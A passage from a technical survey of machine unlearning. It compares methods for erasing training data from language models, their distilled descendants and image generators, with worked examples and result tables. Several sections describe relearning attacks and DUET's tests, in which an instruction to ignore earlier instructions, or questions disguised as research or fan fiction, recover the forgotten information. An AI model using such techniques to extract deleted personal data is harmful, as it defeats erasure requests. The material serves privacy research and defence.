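This moves the weights a fraction ρ of the way back and briefly retrains them on the retain set, the "heal" step. Whatever this retraining does not restore should be what the model learned only from the forget set. If fine-tuning changed the model's outputs linearly, the result would lie exactly a fraction ρ of the way to the oracle. In a test on a 1-billion-parameter model, with ρ = ½ and 32 steps of retraining, the estimate recovered about 80% of the true difference on the forget text. The full method, SHIFT, repeatedly distils an enlarged version of this change into the model. On the fictitious authors, its results were on average 3.7 times closer to the oracle's than those of the next-best method. It also reportedly stays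 near the oracle under relearning attacks.

Like UNDO, SHIFT shrinks the weights and then repairs the model, but it shrinks them towards a checkpoint that was not trained on the forget set. This makes it useful when the data entered a descendant through its own fine-tuning. If the data came from the base model's pretraining, the checkpoint from before fine-tuning was trained on it too. Only the random weights from before pretraining are then certain to be clean, and moving back towards those takes close to as much compute as UNDO.

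### Lee's case against cheap robust unlearning

Lee draws a more pessimistic conclusion in a personal essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. A network trained to predict text uses the same weights for many abilities, so removing one ability thoroughly means rebuilding the structure they share. Lee expects the compute required to grow with the amount that must change. On this view, a method that uses little compute can only suppress behaviour, and robust removal after training may be unachievable with a reasonable amount of compute. Damaging the weights enough is necessary for robust removal but not sufficient, since the ability may still return during repair.

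Oracle matching strongly supports the part of this argument that says training on outputs alone is not enough, but it does not rule out a more targeted way of changing the weights that needs little compute. Roger expects later work to find one, perhaps by adding noise only where it is needed. A participant in the same discussion noted that models often store individual facts in fairly specific places, unlike broad abilities such as deception. If so, a single person's record might be easier to remove than the abilities that Lee's argument is based on. Lee also relies on the claim that hidden traits pass only between models with the same starting weights, but later experiments by Tang and colleagues contradict this claim for preferences.

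Lee sees more promise in training models so that removal is easy later. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes one such method, Selective Gradient Masking, which confines chosen knowledge to designated weights during training. In tests that removed biology learned from Wikipedia, it balanced forgetting and retaining better than filtering the data did. It also withstood fine-tuning attacks, though training took some extra compute. A developer could turn a base model trained this way into a clean teacher by removing the designated weights. But the developer has to choose the knowledge before training, without knowing who will later ask for erasure.

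### Regenerating an actual family of models

Lee and colleagues distilled only students with the same architecture and size as their teacher. Distillation does not require this, so a smaller student with random starting weights should also fail to inherit knowledge that no longer appears in its teacher's outputs. This inference would need to be checked with a relearning test on the smaller student.

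The inference is weaker for families made by pruning and distillation, such as Ministral. A student pruned from the unlearned base would inherit some of its weights, as did the oracle-matching student, which relearned quickly. Pruning damages the model somewhat, so it might act like UNDO's noise step, but none of these studies measured this. Starting the student from random weights would avoid the problem but lose the compute savings that make pruning attractive.

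Upcycling the unlearned base carries a similar risk because the experts would inherit any knowledge that unlearning had only suppressed. The continued training might then restore that knowledge, as harmless training did in Marosi and Antal's chess models.

The computation required depends on the number of descendants. Suppose a developer trained a 24-billion-parameter base model on 10 trillion tokens and distilled a 3-billion-parameter student on 1 trillion. Let one unit of computation be the amount needed to run a billion parameters forward over a trillion tokens, and assume training takes three times as much.

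| Step | Calculation | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the base without the forget set | 3 × 24 × 10 | 720 |
| Distil one student | (24 + 3 × 3) × 1 | 33 |
| Distil ten students | 10 × 33 | 330 |

Regenerating one student from an unlearned base would take about 4% of the computation needed to retrain the base and then distil (33 of 753 units). For ten students, the share rises to 31% (330 of 1,050). Rerunning the unlearning would take very little computation by comparison. Lee and colleagues unlearned their language model with GradDiff or MaxEnt in 100 steps of four documents, using less than 0.1% as many tokens as its pretraining. If the developer would have distilled a new student anyway, regeneration adds only the computation needed to unlearn the teacher.

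These figures don't include any training the old student received after distillation. If a developer had adapted it for a hospital or trained it to follow instructions, they would need to repeat that work on the new student, with the forget set removed from the later data as well. The blog post notes that developers typically distil before this stage, so the new student would normally lack this training. Copying the old student's later weight changes to the new one would be unreliable, because there is no known correspondence between the two students' weights.

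Lee and colleagues aimed to remove capabilities, which they say differs from deletion for privacy. Their forget data made up half of the language model's pretraining text and taught one broad skill, whereas one person's records might be a few pages among trillions of tokens. The experiments show that a fresh student can avoid learning Korean when its teacher stops producing it, but they do not establish that the student would avoid learning a single address that the teacher has been trained not to mention.

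## Correcting output probabilities and distilling the correction

A developer could keep a descendant and correct its output probabilities instead of regenerating it. A correction can transfer between language models with unrelated weights if they share a vocabulary, the list of tokens they can output. Output number 500 then stands for the same token in each model, so a developer can add a change in one model's outputs to the other's.

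### The offset formula

The correction comes from a small helper model in two versions, one from before unlearning and one from after. For each possible next token,

log P_corrected = log P_descendant + α (log P_after − log P_before) + c

The formula multiplies the descendant's probability by (P_after / P_before)^α, where α sets the strength of the correction, and the constant c rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Where the two helpers agree, the ratio is 1 and the descendant's prediction stays the same.

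Suppose the prompt is "She lives in" and only three tokens can follow, each the name of a city. The descendant has learned that the woman lives in Leeds. A retrained reference would have no information about her, so it would give each city a probability of one third.

| | Leeds | York | Hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper before unlearning | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Helper after unlearning | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
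| Ratio | 1/3 | 2 | 2 |
| Descendant | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Corrected descendant, α = 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Corrected descendant, α = 2 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

With α = 1, the products are 0.267, 0.2 and 0.2, and dividing each by their sum gives the corrected probabilities. Leeds is still the most likely answer. With α = 2, Leeds is suspiciously unlikely. An α of about 1.16 would match the reference, but a developer without a reference can't find that value by matching.

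The right strength also differs between descendants. A distilled student that never learned the address might already assign each city a probability of one third. The same correction with α = 1 would cut Leeds to 8% and raise the other two to 46% each, and Leeds' low probability could reveal that it was the deleted answer. Applying one correction to every descendant may therefore overcorrect those that inherited the least from the deleted data.

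### Offset unlearning and unlearning from logit difference

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) first used the formula for unlearning, in *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*. They start with two identical small models, so the correction is zero at first. They then train one with an ordinary unlearning objective, computed on the large model's corrected output. The large model stays frozen, and the method needs only its *logits*, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. A developer could therefore correct a descendant without access to its weights.

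Their tests used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 fictitious authors, 10 of whom the model had to forget. They tuned each method until the model's answers about those 10 overlapped with the correct answers roughly as much as a retrained model's did. The table shows this overlap (ROUGE) for two of the four objectives they tried. Relabelling trains the model to reply that it doesn't have the information.

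| Model | Forgotten authors | Other fictitious authors | Real authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 95.6 | 96.3 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Retrained | 38.9 | 95.8 | 89.5 | 85.5 |
| Gradient ascent on the large model | 38.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 | 80.2 |
| Gradient ascent through the offset | 38.6 | 41.0 | 75.0 | 82.1 |
| Relabelling on the large model | 38.1 | 85.0 | 82.5 | 87.7 |
| Relabelling through the offset | 36.3 | 72.4 | 78.7 | 86.9 |

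With gradient ascent, the offset did much less damage than direct unlearning to answers about real authors. But with all four objectives, it did more damage to answers about the other fictitious authors, who most resemble the forgotten ones. Relabelling also left much of the forgotten information in the outputs. The model no longer wrote the correct answers, but their probability score was still 91.5, compared with 15.2 for the retrained model.

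In *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduce ULD (Unlearning from Logit Difference), which trains an assistant model to learn the forget documents and to give every token the same probability on retained text. The assistant is built from the first few layers of the original model and a small set of added weights. The corrected logits are the original model's minus α times the assistant's. In the offset formula, the assistant replaces P_before, and P_after is a uniform distribution.

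Learning a few documents is an ordinary training task with a natural stopping point, unlike gradient ascent. Ji and colleagues report that ULD preserved all of the model's general performance on TOFU, while competing methods lost 17% on average for comparable forgetting. ULD also cut training time to less than a third.

However, suppressing the right answer does not make a model respond as if it had never read the documents. In one of their examples, the forget document is about Isaac Newton. After ten passes over the data, the corrected model answers a question about Newton's birth by claiming that he never existed. ULD has a further drawback for erasure requests, because the developer has to keep running the assistant, a new model trained to memorise the deleted records, for as long as the correction is in use.

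### A guarantee for corrected outputs

Both methods leave α for the developer to choose. Dine and Furon (2026), in *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy Based Unlearning*, derive a safe range for it. They call the strength η and the helpers *proxies*. One proxy, p̂, models all the original data, and the other, p̂_r, models only the retained data. Let f be the original model's probabilities, q_η the corrected ones, and p_r the true probabilities in the retained data. With every KL divergence averaged over inputs x,

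KL(p_r ‖ q_η) = KL(p_r ‖ f) + Z(η) + η [KL(p_r ‖ p̂_r) − KL(p_r ‖ p̂)]

where Z(η) is the average over inputs of log Σ_y f(y|x) · (p̂_r(y|x) / p̂(y|x))^η.

Z is zero at η = 0. If p̂ fits the original data better than p̂_r does, Z first falls below zero and then rises, and η_max is the point where it returns to zero. The theorem has two conditions:

- η is between 0 and η_max;
- p̂_r is on average at least as close to p_r as p̂ is.

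Neither added term can then be positive, so the corrected model is on average no further from p_r than the original.

If the Leeds prompt were the only input, η_max would be about 2.2. Using it would reduce the divergence from 0.51 to 0.30, consistent with the theorem, but η = 1 would reduce it to 0.01. A "safe" η is therefore one that does no worse than leaving the model unchanged. In Dine and Furon's experiments, however, η_max was nearly always close to the best value.

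A second result allows for inaccurate proxies. When η is near 1, the remaining error depends mostly on the difference between the two proxies' errors, plus the original model's training error and a term that shrinks with the size of the forget set. Two inaccurate proxies can therefore give a good correction if their errors are similar, which is a reason to build both by the same procedure.

A developer can check only part of the second condition, by comparing the proxies on held-out retained data, because p_r is unknown on the forget set. If the check fails, the method sets η_max to zero and leaves the model unchanged. When Dine and Furon deliberately degraded the proxies, the condition failed in many runs, and the check missed few or none of these failures.

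They tested the method only on image classifiers. In one experiment, a network trained to sort pictures into vehicles and animals had to forget the airplanes. The original network labelled every airplane in the forget set a vehicle, while a network retrained without airplanes labelled 59.1% of them vehicles. The correction that came closest to the retrained network used simple statistical models of image features and labelled 61.9% vehicles. Given 10% of the retraining time, gradient ascent labelled 0% vehicles and fine-tuning on the retained images labelled 95.7%. The correction reduced the divergence from the retrained network on these images from 5.0 to 0.48, but two independently retrained networks differed by 0.01.

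The choice of η mattered most when the proxies were poor. In a separate test, the proxies came from classifiers whose training had stopped early. With η = 1, accuracy on the airplanes stayed at 94.3%. With η_max, which was about 2.4, it was 54.7%, close to the retrained network's 51.6%.

The guarantee covers the average over inputs, and Dine and Furon state that it does not guarantee privacy for individual examples. If one input in a million concerns the woman in Leeds, the average divergence can fall while her address stays as likely as before. They also show that ULD fits their formula, with the text so far as the input and the next token as the answer, but they did not test η_max on a language model.

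### Divergence Decoding

In *Divergence Decoding*, Merchant and Levy (2026) use no unlearning objective. On TOFU, they use ordinary training to fine-tune one small helper model on all the data and another on only the retain set. The linear version of their method then applies the offset formula, while a rank-based version blocks the *k* tokens on which the models diverge most.

The experiments used helpers with 1 billion parameters to correct Llama 3.1-8B. In the table, higher scores are better, and utility is relative to the original model. The privacy score falls if a model forgets too little or too much. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three.

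| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Retrained model | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Divergence Decoding, linear | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Divergence Decoding, rank-based | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Representation misdirection | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
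| ULD | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Offset unlearning | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.28 |

The rank-based version has the highest overall score, but it forgets more than the retrained model does, so the linear version is better for matching that model. ULD's utility of 0.42 is far from the zero loss of utility that Ji and colleagues reported. Merchant and Levy ran ULD as a competitor, on a different model and with a newer scoring system that also penalises incoherent answers, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But they show that the 2024 methods are sensitive to the setting.

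The linear version worked best at α = 1.5. At α = 1, its overall score was only 0.59. Merchant and Levy found the best value by comparing scores across many settings on a benchmark that supplies a retrained model. A developer handling a real request would not have that model, and no one has yet tested η_max as a substitute.

With 3-billion-parameter helpers from the Llama 3.2 family, the linear version scored 0.79. Llama 3.2-3B is a pruned descendant of Llama 3.1-8B, so the correction passed between a pruned model and its ancestor without any record of which parts survived pruning. However, it went from the smaller model to the larger one, and each had learned the fictitious authors through its own fine-tuning. The test therefore doesn't show that the same correction would remove something a pruned model had inherited.

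The method did less well on MUSE. It was only marginally better than the strongest alternatives on questions about the forgotten news articles, and worse than some of them at preventing word-for-word copying. Replacing the helpers with tables of three-word sequences worked surprisingly well on some MUSE tests but failed almost completely on TOFU, where questions are less like the training text.

A shared vocabulary also mattered. Merchant and Levy matched tokens from different vocabularies by spelling and tried helpers from the OLMo, Gemma and Qwen families. They describe the results as close to those of same-family helpers, but on TOFU the best overall score was 0.59, lower than that of negative preference optimization. A descendant with a new vocabulary would probably get a less accurate correction.

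Running two helpers with n parameters each alongside a model with N parameters increases computation by a fraction 2n/N, or 25% for the 1-billion-parameter pair. Using the base as the helper could defeat the purpose of a small descendant. For example, correcting a 3-billion-parameter student with two versions of a 24-billion-parameter base, from before and after unlearning, would add 16 times the student's computation. A small pair trained for the correction would be more practical. But if the deleted records came from pretraining data, the clean helper must not have seen them in pretraining either.

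### Removing the correction, and building it into the weights

The main objection to all these methods is that they don't change the descendant. Its weights still hold whatever it learned from the forget set, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the helpers. For a model on customers' phones or released for download, the correction helps only if the user chooses to apply it.

Merchant and Levy argue that changing the weights is often unnecessary and can harm the model more than steering its outputs does. Their argument is most persuasive when only the developer runs the model and customers use it over the internet. Even then, the developer keeps a model that can produce the deleted record.

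The alternative is to distil the corrected outputs into the model's own weights. Merchant and Levy freeze the corrected system as the teacher and train the original model, as the student, to match the teacher's probabilities on the forget set. On TOFU, the distilled model scored 0.51 for forgetting, 0.89 for privacy and 0.95 for utility. Its overall score was 0.73, lower than the teacher's 0.78 but higher than that of any other method they tested that changes weights.

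The developer can then release a single model of the original size, with no helper to remove. Distillation also soon saves computation when the forget set is small. By Merchant and Levy's formula, with an 8-billion-parameter model, 1-billion-parameter helpers and ten passes over the forget set, distilling takes less computation than running the helpers once the model has processed about 130 times as many tokens as the forget set contains. For 10,000 tokens of personal records, that is 1.3 million tokens.

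A fixed teacher also gives training a clear target. Dine and Furon found that distilling their corrected classifiers was fast and stable, whereas gradient ascent moved the model further from the retrained network the longer it ran. But their theorem applies to the corrected probabilities, so its guarantee holds for a distilled model only to the extent that the model reproduces them.

Some evidence suggests that the change is more than superficial. When Merchant and Levy sampled many answers to each question, the distilled model leaked no more than the retrained one. They also found that the distillation loss produced the largest gradients in the middle of the network, where earlier research had located many stored facts. But a large gradient shows only where training pushes the weights. Merchant and Levy did not run a relearning test, and their student started from the original weights. Lee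 and colleagues found that under this condition, knowledge was retained despite matched outputs.

None of these studies tried distilling the corrected descendant into a new student with random weights, which would be more robust. This would take as much computation as other forms of regeneration, but the teacher would already have the old descendant's fine-tuning, so the new student could learn the specialised behaviour along with the correction.

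### DUET and the prompt-steered teacher

A developer can also get a corrected teacher without training any helpers. In *DUET*, the teacher is the original model with an added instruction, for example to answer as if it had never known about the Harry Potter books. The student is the same model without the instruction. For each question, DUET trains the student to match the teacher's 1,000 highest logits at the start of the answer. It uses the same loss on unrelated questions to preserve general knowledge.

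The Harry Potter experiment used 100 forget questions totaling 1,319 tokens, whereas the books contain about 1.44 million. Training doesn't require answers to the questions, so for an erasure request, the developer could ask where the woman lives without using the record of her address, though the question would still name her.

The paper also tested how easily a user could cancel the instruction by telling the model to ignore it. The scores measure overlap with the correct answers to 500 questions about the books, so lower is better.

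| Model | Normal questions | With an instruction to ignore earlier instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.2-3B | 39.99 | 40.59 |
| Original with the forgetting prompt | 4.52 | 37.62 |
| DUET | 5.98 | 7.27 |

The benefit of distillation is clearest here. The prompt alone gave almost no protection once a user overrode it, while the distilled model kept nearly all of its forgetting. The distilled model's score on retained questions fell from 84.29 to 78.33, and its MMLU accuracy barely changed.

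The choice of teacher strongly affects the results. A teacher unlearned by gradient ascent scores 0 on the forget questions, but its student scored 19.54 on them and only 42.86 on retained ones. Copying the teacher only on the forget questions raised the retained score to 77.82 but made the forget score slightly worse, at 20.32, contrary to the paper's claim that forgetting improved. Prompting the teacher to refuse every question also gave poor results, with 25.59 on forget questions and 50.54 on retained ones. Combining several teachers gave worse results than using one good prompt.

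DUET's protection against more elaborate prompts is limited. Attackers who disguised questions as academic research or requests for fan fiction recovered the forgotten information in about 36% of attempts, compared with 38% for the next-best method. Forgetting was also weaker in other models. The score on the 500 questions fell from 50.40 to 24.58 in Mistral-7B and from 31.89 to 16.72 in Qwen2.5-3B.

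DUET has an advantage for a family of descendants because each member can be its own teacher if it follows instructions well enough. A small student that doesn't could instead learn from the prompted base, if they share a vocabulary. Matching a retrained reference would be harder, because the student learns to refuse. If a model guesses when asked about strangers but always refuses questions about one woman, it reveals that someone asked for her data to be deleted. Like the distilled version of Divergence Decoding, a DUET student starts from weights trained on the forget set, and the DUET paper doesn't test relearning by fine-tuning.

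### Inverse distillation for image generators

Developers can also remove data while distilling image generators. Many of these generators refine random noise over a long series of steps, and developers distil them into students that need only one. *Data Unlearning via Inverse Distillation*, from September 2026, removes the forget set during that conversion, without using retained images.

Ordinary inverse distillation tries to infer the set of images the teacher was trained on. The unlearning version supplies the forget images, and the student generates the rest. Suppose two of ten equally common classes must be forgotten, and every 100 images in the mixture include 20 real forget images and 80 from the student. The teacher's training data also contains 20 forget images per 100, so the mixture matches it only if all 80 of the student's images belong to the other classes.

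In symbols, let π be the share of forget data in the original training set and ρ its share in the mixture. A perfect match requires

ρ p_forget + (1 − ρ) p_student = π p_forget + (1 − π) p_retain

If ρ = π, the only solution is p_student = p_retain. In the paper's theorem, this result applies at the optimum and assumes the teacher has fitted its training data perfectly.

The method alternates between training an auxiliary model on the mixture and updating the student to bring the auxiliary model closer to the teacher. If the student produces forgotten images, the mixture contains too many of them and the auxiliary model diverges from the teacher.

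The main experiments removed the digits 3 and 7 from MNIST, and cars and trucks from CIFAR-10. FID measures image quality as the distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better.

| Data and type of teacher | FID, student of retrained teacher | FID, inverse distillation | Images in the two forgotten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, flow matching | 5.72 | 3.57 | 0.16% and 0.16% |
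| CIFAR-10, flow matching | 5.12 | 5.81 | 0.56% and 0.39% |
| MNIST, score-based | 1.20 | 1.65 | 0.63% and 0.32% |
| CIFAR-10, score-based | 2.82 | 3.15 | 1.11% and 1.25% |

With ordinary distillation, each of these classes made up 7.6% to 10.7% of the images. Inverse distillation nearly eliminated them, and image quality was only slightly worse than the retrained reference's in three of the four cases. According to the paper, the apparent improvement in the fourth case should be treated with caution because its baseline was sensitive to the training setup. The paper doesn't report a forgotten-class rate for students of retrained teachers, and some of the remaining 1% may be classifier errors that a clean student would also produce.

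The theory worked better for score-based models, where the expected value of ρ = 0.2 gave the results above. Flow-matching models needed 0.4 on MNIST and 0.6 on CIFAR-10. With ρ = 0.2 on CIFAR-10, cars and trucks each still made up more than 3% of the images. The researchers chose the higher values using retained images, which the method is supposed to do without. In longer flow-matching runs, the forgotten classes began to return after about 20,000 updates, so the developer would have to stop at the right checkpoint.

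Removing one person's photograph would be much harder than removing a class. If the photograph were one of 50,000 training images, ρ would be 0.00002, and the student could occasionally reproduce it with almost no effect on the loss. The experiments measured how often whole classes appeared but did not check whether a student could still generate a particular training image.

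## Rebuilding an update from its effect on activations

Correcting outputs requires the two models to share a vocabulary or a set of labels. A developer can instead transfer a deletion through the *activations*, the numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next. The developer computes a weight update that changes the descendant's activations in the same way that the deletion changed the base model's.

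Three methods from 2026, THESEUS, BiCo and ARIADNE, work roughly this way. They were designed to transfer a skill that a *source* model gained by fine-tuning to a *target* model with a different width (the number of values in each activation) or depth (the number of layers). For a deletion, the base would be the source and the descendant would be the target.

### Padding, cropping and direct addition

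The simplest alternative is to force the source's weight difference into the target's shape. Most tests of this used CLIP vision transformers and eight image tasks, ranging from satellite photographs to handwritten digits. Rinaldi and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on each task and padded its weight difference with zeros to fit the wider ViT-B/16+. Adding the padded difference lowered the wider model's average accuracy by 0.26 percentage points, from 58.76% to 58.50%. Fine-tuning the wider model directly raised its accuracy by 31.63 points.

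Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, ran similar tests and found more damage. The table shows the change in average accuracy, in percentage points. The first column of results is from Rinaldi and colleagues, and the second is from Son and colleagues.

| Source and target | Adjustment to the difference | Change at the best scaling | Change at full strength |
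|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 to the wider ViT-B/16+ | Pad with zeros | −0.26 | −3.91 |
| ViT-B/16 to a ViT-B/16 with other pre-training data | None | +0.28 | −7.95 |
| ViT-B/16+ to the narrower ViT-B/16 | Crop | – | −17.47 |

The scaling probably explains much of the gap between the columns. Rinaldi and colleagues tried several strengths for each difference and reported the best, so they could shrink a useless difference until it did little harm. At full strength, even a difference of the right shape lowered the score by almost 8 points. In both sets of experiments, the naive edits transferred almost none of the skill.

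### Orthogonal Procrustes alignment

Two networks can organise the same inputs similarly but along different axes. Son and colleagues compared two ViT-B/16 models with different pre-training data. Largely the same inputs resembled each other in both models, but the activations had almost no similarity when compared unit by unit. Rotating one model's activations to fit the other's greatly increased that similarity.

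*Orthogonal Procrustes alignment* finds the best such rotation. Let H_A and H_B hold the two models' activations for the same inputs, with one row per input and one column per unit. The method looks for the matrix T that minimises

‖H_A T − H_B‖², subject to TTᵀ = I

The constraint allows T to rotate or reflect the activations but not to stretch them. Expanding the square gives

‖H_A‖² − 2 tr(TᵀC) + ‖H_B‖², where C = H_Aᵀ H_B

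and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the middle term depends on T, so the best T is the one that makes tr(TᵀC) largest. A singular value decomposition writes C as UΣVᵀ, a rotation, a stretch and another rotation. The solution is T = UVᵀ, which keeps the two rotations and drops the stretch.

For example, suppose the base is the network with two hidden units from the first section. Fact A produces the activations (1, 0), fact B produces (0, 1), and the output weights are (1, 1). This time, the student mixes the facts across its units. A produces (0.6, 0.8), B produces (−0.8, 0.6), and the output weights are (−0.2, 1.4), so the output is still 1 for both facts. No reordering of units can match the two models, but a rotation can:

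T = C = [0.6, 0.8; −0.8, 0.6]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Deleting A from the base changes its output weights by (−1, 0). Multiplying that difference by T gives (−0.6, −0.8).

| Student | Output weights | Output for A | Output for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | (−0.2, 1.4) | 1 | 1 |
| Plus the base's difference | (−1.2, 1.4) | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Plus the rotated difference | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 | 1 |

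The rotated difference removes A and leaves B unchanged, but it works this well only because the student responds to A as strongly as the base does. If A produced (0.3, 0.4) in the student, and larger output weights made up for the weaker response, the Procrustes map would be the same. The rotated difference would then lower the output for A by only 0.5, leaving half of it in place.

### The THESEUS transport rule

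THESEUS applies this idea to both sides of a layer. A linear layer with weights θ turns its inputs into outputs by H_out = H_in θᵀ, so an update τ_A to the source changes the source's outputs by H_in,A τ_Aᵀ. Rinaldi and colleagues describe the effect of the update by comparing that change with the original outputs:

G_A = (H_in,A τ_Aᵀ) H_out,Aᵀ

Entry (*i*, *j*) measures how closely the change at token *i* lines up with the original output at token *j*. In an image model, a token is a patch of the image. G_A has one row and one column per token, so its size does not depend on the model's width. The aim is to find a target update τ_B that gives the same matrix:

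H_in,B τ_Bᵀ H_out,Bᵀ ≈ H_in,A τ_Aᵀ H_out,Aᵀ

Many updates could satisfy this. To choose one, THESEUS computes a Procrustes map T_in for the layer's inputs and another, T_out, for its outputs. It then replaces H_in,B with H_in,A T_in and H_out,B with H_out,A T_out. The two sides are now equal if

T_in τ_Bᵀ T_outᵀ = τ_Aᵀ

Because each map satisfies TTᵀ = I, one solution is

τ_B = T_outᵀ τ_A T_in

The update therefore translates the target's input into the source's coordinates, applies the source's update, and translates the result back. (The paper's main formula has the transposes the other way round, which works only for equal widths, but the derivation in its appendix leads to the form above.)

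The transported update has the same overall size as the original when the target is wider than the source. When the target is narrower, the maps keep only the part of the update along the directions that the two models share most strongly.

THESEUS estimates the maps from a set of *calibration inputs*, without training the target. The table shows the gains for the wider vision model, using batches of 32 images.

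| Method | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Padding | −0.26 |
| THESEUS, 1 batch | +5.83 |
| THESEUS, 10 batches | +9.59 |
| THESEUS, 50 batches | +10.72 |
| Fine-tuning the target | +31.63 |

With ten batches, THESEUS achieved 30% of the gain from fine-tuning, and using five times as many images added only about one point. A random update sent through the same maps gained less than half a point, so the improvement comes from the source's update.

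The rotation constraint also matters. When Rinaldi and colleagues solved the matching problem by matrix inversion instead, accuracy fell by 16.38 points with one batch. Inversion can greatly magnify directions that are barely present in the calibration inputs.

THESEUS also worked from the wider model to a narrower one of equal depth, gaining 9.09 points compared with 25.83 for fine-tuning. Between two models of the same shape, it gained 15.16 points out of a possible 32.01. Results were weaker for a language model writing summaries. The transported update raised the score for overlap with reference summaries from 0.105 to at most 0.144, which the paper presents as a 36.5% improvement. Fine-tuning reached 0.282, so the update achieved only about a fifth of the available gain.

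### BiCo: aligning outputs by their gradients

BiCo changes how the output map is estimated. Its starting point is the way training builds a weight difference. In one step of gradient descent, a linear layer's weights change by −η gᵀx, where x is the layer's input, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, and η is the step size. Adding up all the steps gives

τ = −Σ η_t g_tᵀ x_t

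The input side of a weight difference is therefore made of activations and the output side of gradients, so Son and colleagues argue that each side needs its own kind of alignment. BiCo estimates its input map from activations, as THESEUS does, and its output map from gradients, then applies the same transport rule. The equation is exact only for plain gradient descent. Son and colleagues fine-tuned their models with AdamW, which rescales every step, so the equation is an approximation for those models.

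With 100 calibration images, BiCo raised the wider vision model's accuracy from 57.66% to 76.54%. That gain of 18.88 points is just over half the 35.24 points that fine-tuning gained. THESEUS gained 3.81 points in the same experiment.

A test with two models of the same shape supports the argument for gradients. The target started at 62.19%. Aligning only the inputs gave 61.18%, only the outputs 70.45%, and both 79.66%.

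BiCo's drawback is that it needs labels for the calibration inputs, because it can't compute a gradient without a loss. A developer who has labelled inputs could fine-tune the target on them instead. Son and colleagues compared BiCo with a single step of fine-tuning on the same images, which takes a similar amount of computation. With five images per class, the single step reached 67.16% and BiCo reached 78.53%.

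### ARIADNE: fitting a new update to the change

THESEUS and BiCo start from the source's weight difference. ARIADNE, which Rinaldi and colleagues introduced in October 2026, uses only the source's activations before and after fine-tuning, so it does not have to match the weights of two models with different numbers of layers.

A transformer is a stack of *blocks*, each containing an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. Each block adds its result to a running total called the *residual stream*. ARIADNE works on the residual stream in four steps:

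1. Match each block of the target to the source block at the same relative depth. If the source has D_s blocks and the target D_t, target block *j* is matched to source block round(*j*(D_s − 1)/(D_t − 1)), counting from 0. With 24 source blocks and 12 target blocks, target blocks 0, 1 and 2 are matched to source blocks 0, 2 and 4.
2. Compute a Procrustes map Q from the source's activations to the target's, using both models as they were before fine-tuning.
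3. Subtract the source's activations before fine-tuning, S_base, from those after it, S_ft, and rotate the result into the target's coordinates. This gives the *aligned displacement*, D = (S_ft − S_base)Q.
4. Find a change ΔW to the last feed-forward matrix in the target block that produces this displacement.

The fourth step uses *ridge regression*, which is ordinary least squares with a penalty on large weights. If H holds the target's activations just before that matrix, ARIADNE minimises

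‖HΔW − D‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

and the solution is

ΔW = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹ HᵀD

If the matrix has a bias, ARIADNE subtracts the averages from H and D first and adjusts the bias afterwards. It sets λ automatically to about the average squared length of a row of H.

Regression adapts the update to the target's own activations, which corrects the weakness in the half-strength example. With no penalty, it would change the output weights by (−1.2, −1.6) instead of (−0.6, −0.8) and remove all of A.

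The displacement after a block includes any changes made by earlier blocks. ARIADNE fits each block separately and then adds all the updates at once, so it may count an early change several times. Rinaldi and colleagues scale the combined update by a factor they choose on validation data, which can partly compensate for this.

They tested all three methods between ViT-L/14, which has 24 blocks, and ViT-B/16, which has 12. The table gives the change in average accuracy with ten batches of calibration images.

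| Method | Larger to smaller | Smaller to larger |
|---|---|---|
| THESEUS | −0.01 | +1.72 |
| BiCo | +1.14 | +3.18 |
| ARIADNE | +12.00 | +10.68 |
| ARIADNE, with Q from gradients | +15.34 | +12.63 |
| Fine-tuning the target | +26.24 | +20.71 |

ARIADNE achieved about half of the gain from fine-tuning in each direction. It took 21 seconds per task from the larger model to the smaller one, while the other two methods took about 14 minutes.

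Rinaldi and colleagues tested the method by changing one part at a time. The smaller model gained nothing when a random rotation replaced Q. Matching early blocks to late ones lowered the score by 7.76 points, but shifting every match by one block lowered it by less than a point. Fitting the source's final activations instead of the change in them lowered the score by 3.66 points.

The ranking of the methods is less certain than it looks in the table. Son and colleagues report that BiCo gained 14.18 points from the larger model to the smaller one using 100 images, rather than 1.14. From smaller to larger, they report 83.18% accuracy, a gain of 10.22 points after correcting an error in their published baseline average. THESEUS gained 6.61 points in that direction in its original paper but 1.72 here. The teams matched layers and chose scalings differently, which may explain much of the difference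 in results. In all of these vision tests, however, fine-tuning the target worked much better than any transfer.

### Instruction following and mathematics in Qwen2.5

Rinaldi and colleagues also tested the three methods on Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They measured instruction following with IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit requirements, and mathematics with GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Each score is a percentage, averaged over the two versions of the test.

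| Source and target | Skill | Target before | THESEUS | BiCo | ARIADNE | Fine-tuned target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B to 1.5B | Instructions | 25.37 | 32.64 | 32.17 | 43.52 | 43.83 |
| 1.5B to 0.5B | Instructions | 19.52 | 25.46 | 26.85 | 30.56 | 31.87 |
| 1.5B to 3B | Mathematics | 73.90 | 72.93 | 73.31 | 75.05 | – |
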